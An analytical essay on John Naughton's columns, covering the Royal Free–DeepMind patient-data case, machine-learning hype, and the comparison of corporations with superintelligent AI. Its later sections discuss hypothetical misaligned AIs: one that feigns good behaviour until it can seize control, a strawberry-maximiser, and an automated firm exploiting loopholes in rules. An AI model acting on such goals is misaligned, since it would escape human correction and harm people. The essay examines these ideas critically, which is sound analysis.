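DeepMind announced its health division and Streams on 24 February 2016 without mentioning how many records it held. New Scientist revealed the scale of the transfer on 29 April. DeepMind and the Royal Free replied that they were only building a kidney app, although the agreement allowed much more. In June, a freedom of information request revealed that they had also signed a memorandum in January for a five-year partnership.

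The Royal Free and DeepMind had not consulted the ICO, the health research regulator or the medical devices regulator before the transfer. DeepMind stopped using Streams for several months in 2016 until it had registered the app as a medical device. On 10 November the two sides replaced the original agreement with a set of contracts. Powis (2016), the Royal Free's medical director, listed them in a letter to the National Data Guardian, who advises the health service on confidentiality. Streams went live in February 2017.

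### Was it direct care?

The Data Protection Act 1998 distinguished between a data controller, which decides why and how personal data are used, and a data processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The controller had nearly all the legal duties. The 2015 agreement named the Royal Free as controller and DeepMind as processor.

That label doesn't make the sharing lawful, because the controller still needs a legal basis for it, and a hospital also owes its patients a duty of confidence. The hospital can ask each patient for explicit consent or, for research and some other purposes, apply for official approval to go ahead without it. It can also rely on implied consent, but only for direct care, meaning the treatment of an identified patient. For example, a surgeon can pass notes to a ward nurse because any patient would expect it. The Royal Free relied on implied consent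 for all 1.6 million people.

Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, rejected this in December 2016. In a letter to Powis, *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (2016), she wrote that developing new technology "cannot be regarded as direct care", even if the finished product will provide it. Implied consent depends on what patients would reasonably expect, and she did not believe they would have expected their records to be used this way. Her view became public the following May, when The BMJ's *Patient data were shared with Google on an "inappropriate legal basis"* (2017) reported it.

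Powles, a legal researcher at Cambridge, and Hodson, the journalist behind the New Scientist story, had gone further in March. They argued that DeepMind was a joint controller, whatever the agreement called it, because it decided how to store, structure and test the data, using expertise the hospital lacked. They compared DeepMind to a company in the ICO's guidance that tracks hire cars for a rental firm. The rental firm sets the overall purpose, but the tracking company decides what data to collect and how to analyse it, so the tracking company is more than a processor.

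They also wrote that there was no written evidence that DeepMind had to act only on the Royal Free's instructions. This seems overstated, because Williams found that the agreement did require DeepMind to process the data according to those instructions. But the agreement was so broad that this requirement ruled out very little.

DeepMind and the Royal Free objected in a joint statement that the article was full of errors and misrepresented how the NHS uses technology. They said every trust has IT systems that give clinicians access to current and past records under the same rules. Suppliers of such systems do routinely hold a whole hospital's records, so this is a fair reply to anyone shocked that a company had them. But it doesn't address Caldicott's point, because doctors use those systems to treat people, and in 2015 no doctor was using Streams.

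### The ruling of 3 July 2017

The ICO agreed with Caldicott about direct care. It "was not satisfied that the Royal Free had properly evidenced a condition for processing" without patients' consent, according to the letter quoted in ITPro's *Review agrees that DeepMind-NHS deal "lacked clarity"*. The ICO found breaches of four of the Act's eight principles.

| Principle | What it required | What the ICO found |
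|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fair and lawful processing | The hospital had no proper legal basis and had not adequately informed patients |
| 3 | Data that are relevant and not excessive | The hospital had not shown that a test needed 1.6 million records |
| 6 | Respect for people's rights over their data | Patients could not object to something they did not know about |
| 7 | Measures against unlawful use, including an adequate contract with any processor | The 2015 agreement did too little to limit what DeepMind could do |

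The Royal Free signed an undertaking that, according to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) statement, required it to establish a proper legal basis for the project and for future trials, explain how it would meet its duty of confidence in those trials, complete a privacy impact assessment, and commission an independent audit. The ICO did not order the hospital to stop using Streams or to delete the records.

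The ICO also did not impose a fine. The law firm A&O Shearman doubted that it could have, since the Act allowed fines only for breaches likely to cause substantial damage or distress. The firm's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* also points out that the same faults would have arisen without DeepMind.

Williams later took a narrower view of the testing than the ICO, which had treated all 1.6 million records as part of the test, partly because the Royal Free had said the test required them. According to Hughes, DeepMind used invented patients for the earlier stages. In the final stage, clinicians compared Streams with their usual methods for people whom the kidney team was already treating, and opened the records of perhaps 200 to 300 of them. Williams decided that this was direct care, but she thought it arguable that sending everyone's records some 16 months before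 the launch was not direct care.

### Naughton's column

The Guardian's website published the column as *Giving Google our private NHS data is simply illegal* (2017), with a line below the title calling the hospital's attempt to gloss over the transfer "boneheaded and dishonest". Naughton titled it *DeepMind or DeepMine?* on his blog. The column's opening closely follows the order of Powles and Hodson's article, and its quotation from the ruling comes from the ICO's same-day post, *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case*.

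Naughton was harshest about the Royal Free, which stressed in its statement that it had cooperated fully and called the regulator's guidance helpful. He compared this to "a burglar claiming credit for cooperating with the cops" and thanking them for advice on how to break in legally. The line was popular with critics of the deal, and medConfidential, a campaign group that had complained to the regulators in June 2016, quoted it on 5 July, four days before the column's date. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since the hospital held the records lawfully and went wrong in passing them on. But it captures the tone of the statement, in which the hospital treated a finding against it as a useful clarification.

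The headline's "illegal" is a fair summary of the ruling if it means a breach of data protection law and not a crime, but "simply" is wrong. If a company is processing identifiable records for patients' treatment, a hospital may share them without asking each patient, and by July 2017 Streams was in use on the wards under a new contract. The headline turns the ICO's finding about the testing of Streams in 2015 and 2016 into a general rule about Google, which the ICO never laid down.

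Naughton thought DeepMind's apology was astute, because the company had escaped any sanction. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, posted on 3 July, Suleyman and King (2017) admitted that DeepMind had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and its rules, and had not thought of itself as accountable to patients. "We got that wrong, and we need to do better," they wrote. They did not admit to breaking the law, and described the findings as "about the Royal Free".

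Naughton's reading of the apology is sound, but DeepMind avoided enforcement because the ICO accepted that it was a processor, not because it apologised. The 1998 Act placed almost no enforceable duties on processors. Powles and Hodson's argument about joint control therefore mattered more than anything DeepMind wrote afterwards. Since May 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation and the British law based on it have placed duties directly on processors and allowed regulators to fine them.

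Suleyman and King also wrote that nobody had raised issues about the safety or security of the data. Nobody had questioned the security of the servers, but the Royal Free had breached Principle 7, the Act's security principle, by signing an agreement that put too few limits on DeepMind.

### The audit, Google and the results

The Royal Free hired the law firm Linklaters to carry out the audit. In its May 2018 report, the firm concluded that the hospital had not breached its duty of confidence in testing or running Streams. medConfidential pointed out that the lawyers had excluded a review of events before their appointment, and so did not say whether collecting 1.6 million records had been justified. In her letter *Common law duty of confidentiality* (2018), Information Commissioner Denham asked Caldicott what she thought of the audit's approach. Caldicott replied that she still did not accept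 that the testing was direct care.

In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google, and the move was complete by September 2019. DeepMind had promised that the records would "never be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". Moving the team did not break that promise, because Google could run Streams without linking the records to anything else. But patients now had to rely on Google to keep DeepMind's promise. DeepMind also disbanded the panel of outside reviewers it had appointed to oversee its health work.

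Published evaluations of the app showed mixed results. In 2019 Alistair Connell and colleagues, several of whom DeepMind paid, compared emergency patients with kidney injury before and after the app was introduced, using a hospital without it as a control. Clinicians recognised the condition sooner, and the share of cases they missed fell from 12.4% to 3.3%, but there was no clear improvement in how many patients recovered their kidney function or survived. A companion study of hospital patients estimated savings of about £2,100 per patient, excluding the cost of the technology. The Royal Free introduced a specialist response team and a treatment protocol at the same time as the app, so the gains can't all be credited to the app.

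Hughes told the High Court that Streams had produced an estimated 52,000 alerts, but we can infer little from that number about how many patients benefited. In about November 2019 the Royal Free stopped using the app to detect kidney injury, and by the end of January 2023 it had stopped using it altogether.

### The patients' claim

Andrew Prismall, a Royal Free patient, tried to get compensation from Google and DeepMind on behalf of everyone whose records were in the data. He dropped his first claim, made under data protection law, in January 2022, after the Supreme Court rejected a similar mass claim in *Lloyd v Google*. That April he sued for misuse of private information.

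English law lets one person sue for a group only if all its members have the same interest in the claim. To satisfy that rule, Prismall's lawyers left out everything that varied between patients and claimed only for the minimum harm all of them had suffered. Williams therefore had to consider the weakest case the group could contain. She imagined someone who went to hospital once, perhaps left without seeing a doctor, and mentioned the visit on social media. DeepMind would have received little more than a name, part of an address and a date, and nobody there would have looked at them. Such a person had no realistic prospect of winning more than a trivial sum, so in May 2023 Williams threw out the claim for all 1.6 million patients.

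The average patient had more than 100 messages in the data, and Williams accepted that someone with a long-term kidney condition might have had a great deal of private information transferred. She expressly left open whether such patients could win individual claims. The Court of Appeal dismissed Prismall's appeal on 11 December 2024 and said that a group claim of this kind is "always going to be very difficult to bring" (Evans, 2024, *Representative actions for mis-use of private information*). Neither court decided whether DeepMind had misused anyone's records, and the ICO's ruling against the Royal Free still stands.

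### What happened to the records

Naughton ended his column by noting that the records were still on servers contracted by Google. By then DeepMind had deleted some of them, or was about to. Hughes said that in 2016–17 the Royal Free told DeepMind to delete all records from before about November 2014. The app kept working without them, which supports the ICO's finding that the hospital had not shown why it needed so much data. In 2018 medConfidential was still complaining that DeepMind was copying eight years of data on every patient, which is hard to reconcile with Hughes's evidence.

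In November 2019, more than two years after Naughton's column, the Royal Free ordered a second, larger deletion, which left only data from 1 January 2018 onwards. This removed the entire batch sent in 2015. Williams mentions no further deletion and does not say what happened to the remaining data when the hospital stopped using Streams.

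## Machine-learning hype and corporations as superintelligences, 2018

By the summer of 2018 police forces and parole boards were using machine learning, and Naughton thought too few people were asking how well it worked. In his column of 5 August, *Magical thinking about machine learning won't bring the reality of AI*, Naughton (2018) put some of the blame on Arthur C. Clarke's line that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. People who think of a technology as magic see no point in asking questions about it.

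Naughton wrote that enthusiasts rank AI with the wheel, while pessimists expect the first superintelligent machine to wipe out humanity. He thought the people with the strongest convictions in both camps seemed to know the least about the technology. This is unfair to the pessimists, since Stuart Russell, who had signed the 2014 warning in the Independent with Hawking, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI.

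Naughton saw AI as a "relatively mundane" mixture of machine learning and big data, with nothing magical about it. His example of a result that dazzles executives was Walmart's discovery that Americans stock up on beer and strawberry Pop-Tarts before a hurricane. But the New York Times reported that finding in 2004, well before the machine-learning boom, and Walmart's staff had made it by checking what their shops sold before an earlier storm.

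He was more worried about public authorities adopting the same methods, because a program trained on biased data will reproduce the bias. This can happen in predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime is likely. Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a year, but officers patrol the first twice as heavily and so record 40 offences there and 20 in the second. A program trained on those records will forecast twice as much crime in the first district. If the police then divide their patrols in that ratio, next year's records will match the forecast, so collecting more records of the same kind won't correct the bias.

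Naughton went on to question the technology itself. At NIPS, the field's main conference, in December 2017, the Google researcher Ali Rahimi had compared machine learning to alchemy. Alchemists made real discoveries in metallurgy and glass-making without a sound theory of what they were doing, and Rahimi thought machine-learning researchers were doing the same. One of his examples was batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales the numbers passing between a network's layers. Its inventors believed it worked by stopping those numbers from drifting during training. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT put the drift back, and the networks still trained well.

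Rahimi was right that researchers did not understand some of their own tools. But the alchemy comparison doesn't support the stronger claim suggested by the headline on Naughton's column, that magical thinking about machine learning won't bring the reality of AI any closer. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied to Rahimi that people had built telescopes and steam engines before they had the theory to explain them. Since 2018 AI has advanced enormously by much the same trial and error, and the theory is still far behind.

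### Two columns about one report

Naughton (2018) had made a different argument against the hype in February. *Managing the future that's already here* began with the novelist William Gibson's remark that the future is already here but unevenly distributed. Naughton wrote that superintelligent machines had been "20 to 50 years away ever since we first started worrying about them". He quoted Andrew Ng's joke about overpopulation on Mars and added, "That seems about right to me".

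Meanwhile a handful of powerful companies were using machine learning everywhere. In the column, published by The Guardian (2018) on 25 February, Naughton wrote that a conspiracy theorist might ask whether someone had encouraged the obsession with the far future to divert attention from this. He praised the AI Now Institute at New York University, which studies the social effects of AI, and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a new report by 26 experts. He thought people had begun to notice the accidental harms of legitimate systems but had paid too little attention to deliberate misuse.

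The Observer carried a second column on the same report that day. Malik (2018), in *The need for an intelligent debate about artificial intelligence*, dismissed the warnings from Hawking and Musk as stories that people either believe or don't, like the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. He preferred the report because it dealt with technology that existed or would exist within five years, but he still thought it exaggerated. In one of its scenarios, a cleaning robot slips into Germany's finance ministry, recognises the minister's face and explodes. Malik pointed out that a person could carry in the same bomb, so the ministry's real problem would be its security. Fake videos didn't alarm him either. He argued that Photoshop had existed for 30 years and that fake news spread for social reasons.

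Malik's description of the threat as "sharper forms of the problems with which we are already grappling" is fair to the report, which dealt with hacking, the misuse of drones and robots, and political propaganda. But this doesn't show that the larger fear is a distraction. Malik compared belief in a superintelligent machine to religious faith, but gave no argument that such a machine is impossible or would be safe.

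He also worried about the remedies, including the report's suggestion of limiting some research findings to a few people and institutions. OpenAI tried something similar in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a program that writes text, but published only a small version because it feared misuse. It released the full version that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

### The November argument

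By late November Naughton had found a use for the superintelligent machines that he had told readers in February to worry about less. Naughton, in *We already know what it's like to live under Artificial Intelligences*, started with I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine and asked when such machines would come and what it would be like to live under them. His argument runs as follows:

1. Superintelligent machines will take "longer than you think" to build.
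2. Corporations already have resources and lifespans far beyond any person's, and purposes of their own.
3. They care only about themselves, and they obey the letter of the law and no more.
4. Living with corporations therefore shows what it would be like to live under superintelligent machines.
5. The task is to design machines that behave better than corporations do.

The first claim doesn't affect the rest, because the comparison would be just as good if the machines arrived next year. The conclusion depends on whether companies are enough like those machines for the fourth claim to follow from the second and third.

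### Earlier versions

The comparison goes back to at least 2013. *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, an essay on the blog Quiet Babylon that year, takes up a thought experiment about an AI whose only aim is to have people press a button when it answers correctly. The AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to kill everyone and keep the button pressed continuously. The blogger's reaction was "we already have one of those". For a long time companies made profits mainly by inventing things and serving customers, so pursuing profit looked like pursuing human welfare. The blogger asks what happens once companies find it easier to reshape politics and the planet.

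A more cheerful version appeared in 2015 on Edge, where Naughton also published that year. *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* calls corporations "sociopaths" that have done great damage, but says they mostly obey the law and provide useful things. It argues that companies run by machines would do the same, only better. It sees the main danger in superintelligent governments, which make their own laws and can torture and kill.

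The best-known version came from the science-fiction writer Chiang (2017) in December 2017. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* discusses an example of Musk's, in which an AI built to pick strawberries destroys civilisation to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang thought technologists believed in this machine because it behaved like their own companies, which pursue market share whatever the consequences. The same month, the novelist Charles Stross called corporations "slow AIs" in a talk in Leipzig (Boing Boing, 2017). He also quoted an eighteenth-century legal definition of a corporation as having "perpetual succession under an artificial form" (Boucher, *Notes from Charles Stross, "Dude, you broke the future," talk*). Naughton's claim about lifespans is based on this ability of a corporation to carry on as new members replace old ones, although the average company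 lasts only about 30 years.

Chiang wanted companies to behave better than the machines they feared, but Naughton drew the opposite lesson and wanted people to build machines that behave better than companies.

Chiang had also considered the suspicion, which Naughton attributed to a conspiracy theorist, that technology companies were spreading fear of AI to distract the public. If they were, Chiang reasoned, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook ought to be issuing the loudest warnings, but Zuckerberg was "pretty complacent about AI". That was a good reply in 2017, but it became weaker in May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction. Malik (2024), in *Fear of democracy as fear of technology*, revived the charge in the Observer, under a headline about tech giants "inciting existential fears to evade scrutiny". But people can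 sincerely believe a warning that serves their interests, and it can also be true.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made this point against Chiang in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). Hollywood celebrities warn about global warming and some people in Hollywood behave terribly, he argued, but nobody learns anything about the climate from combining these facts. Alexander also noted that the theory of AI risk originated outside Silicon Valley. He accepted that companies resemble superintelligences, since both pursue a simple goal relentlessly, but denied that this was a reason to stop worrying about the machines.

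### How intelligent is a company?

Bostrom describes three kinds of superintelligence, which involve thinking faster, combining many minds, or thinking better thoughts. A corporation comes close only to the second, according to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone because the job divides into pieces that individuals can do. But no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists working together would probably not have invented general relativity.

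A simple model shows how little a company gains from numbers when it needs one good idea. Robert Miles, in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, a video about artificial general intelligence, supposes that people's ideas vary in quality around an average of 100, with a standard deviation of 20. Everyone suggests one idea and the company picks the best. If the ideas follow a bell curve and are independent of one another, the average quality of the winner is:

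| People suggesting ideas | Average quality of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 7 billion | about 228 |

(Miles's own simulation gives lower figures, with the best of a thousand ideas at around 135, which would fit a standard deviation of about 11.) Going from ten people to a hundred adds 19 points, and going from a hundred to a thousand adds only 15.

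Even this makes companies look more capable than they are, because colleagues tend to have the same ideas and somebody in charge has to recognise the best one. Miles gives the example of AlphaGo's move 37, which a professional commentator first took for a mistake. A company playing Go by committee would probably have rejected the move.

Companies are also slow to react. Miles compares them to sending a disk by post, which delivers a huge amount of data but takes days to arrive. A company can do more work in a week than any person, but it can't react faster than the people who make its decisions. He thinks this is a large part of why companies are relatively controllable, since even governments can sometimes keep up with them.

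Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, adds several other restraints on companies. A company has rivals its own size and must deal with governments, trading partners and public opinion. Its directors can go to prison for what they do on its behalf, while much of the benefit goes to others. Even a tobacco company consists of people who would object to being turned into paper clips. A company also cannot improve the brains of its staff or make perfectly cooperative copies of its best employee, whereas a machine might be able to improve and copy itself in these ways.

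This counts against the fourth step of Naughton's argument. People have experience of living with corporations, which are powerful and selfish but can usually be sued, taxed, regulated or broken up, and none of living with something that acts faster than any court and doesn't need employees. If Naughton's readers took the comparison literally, they would underestimate the danger.

### Goals without malice

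The comparison works better as evidence about goals. Chiang found it odd that an AI able to solve problems no human could would never ask whether covering the Earth with strawberries was a good idea. But he answered this himself when he turned to corporations. The people who run them can ask such questions, but capitalism doesn't reward them for it. Alexander makes the same point about Facebook. Its staff know that people value offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Understanding what people want is different from being motivated to provide it, and the difference can cause harm even if nobody in the company is malicious.

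Naughton's remark about the letter of the law also applies here. A law changes how a company may make money but not its goal of making money. In *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), Alexander imagines a fully automated corporation that would profit from paving over the Amazon. If Brazil bans the practice and the corporation's programmers tell it to obey local rules, it will look for a loophole, and the cleverer it is, the more likely it is to find one. Rules added to a bad goal therefore protect less well against a superintelligence than against an ordinary company, and ordinary companies are already bad at respecting the spirit of rules.

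The same essay describes how a company might lose its human restraints. In its example, a firm that makes batteries for electric cars replaces its inventor with a design program, its workers with robots and its chief executive with an algorithm, and each change raises profits. An automated fund buys the shares. Eventually the firm sells its batteries only to other automated firms, for trucks that carry their raw materials, and the whole system grows without serving anyone. Alexander doubted that this last stage would happen except by accident, because the first firms must sell to people and human investors must own the first shares. He also thought that a superintelligence would probably emerge from a laboratory before such an economy could develop.

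The earlier stages are already happening. Miles assumed for simplicity that companies don't use AI, and his point about speed depends on that assumption. As the 2015 Edge essay pointed out, investment banks already had machines trading on the world's exchanges faster than any person can. Alexander mentions two pricing programs that accidentally pushed a book on fly genetics above $20 million. Companies that work this way are becoming more like the machines Naughton compared them to and losing some of the slowness that made them easier to control.

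### "Longer than you think"

The claim that superintelligence will take "longer than you think" is hard to assess because it depends on what the reader thinks. In February Naughton had given a range of 20 to 50 years, although he was mocking forecasts that never seem to get any closer. He had also defined superintelligent machines as ones with human-level general intelligence, a much lower standard than Bostrom's. Researchers at the time also expected a long wait. A 2016 survey of 352 of them by Katja Grace and colleagues produced a combined forecast of a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within 45 years.

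In 2022, the combined forecast in a similar survey still gave a 50% chance of such machines by about 2060. When Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, that date had moved up to 2047, and the researchers gave a 10% chance by 2027.

The year 2047 is 29 years after 2018, within Naughton's range. But a forecast that moves 13 years between surveys is poor support for any date. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows how far AI has since come in mathematics, though mathematics is only one kind of intellectual work.

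Nobody has yet built a machine that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, and Naughton may still prove right about some of his readers. But he treated the question as more or less settled, and anyone who relied on his answer to put off thinking about superintelligence until mid-century would have taken a large risk.

### Later columns

In January 2019, in *Media credulity and AI hype*, Naughton discussed the companies' own account of AI, in which there may be occasional glitches but progress is good for humanity and, in any case, unstoppable. He described this account as one part fact, three parts "self-serving corporate cant" and one part technological fantasy. He was continuing his argument from August 2018, but put more of the blame on the people who sell the technology.

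Naughton changed his mind about fears of AI in December 2021, when Russell gave the BBC's Reith lectures on the subject. Russell argued that researchers judge a machine by how well it achieves the objective they give it, but that outside the laboratory they can't specify the objective completely. Naughton called Russell a world leader in the field and took the warning seriously. In February 2018 he had agreed with the joke about Mars, but he now cited it as an example of how the industry and AI researchers scoff at such fears.

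He then repeated the comparison with corporations more strongly, writing that we already live in a world of superintelligent machines because the collective IQ of a company's staff far exceeds that of ordinary people. This is the weakest version of the argument, since IQs don't add up, as the example of the ten thousand physicists shows. He used Facebook as his example, citing a 2016 memo in which the executive Andrew Bosworth defended everything the company did to grow, including "questionable contact importing practices". Naughton read the memo as a plain statement of Facebook's overriding objective. But when it leaked in 2018, Bosworth said he had written it to provoke debate and had not agreed with it even then, and Zuckerberg said he strongly disagreed with it. Facebook's leaders could dispute the company's goals in a way that would not happen within a machine with a single fixed goal.
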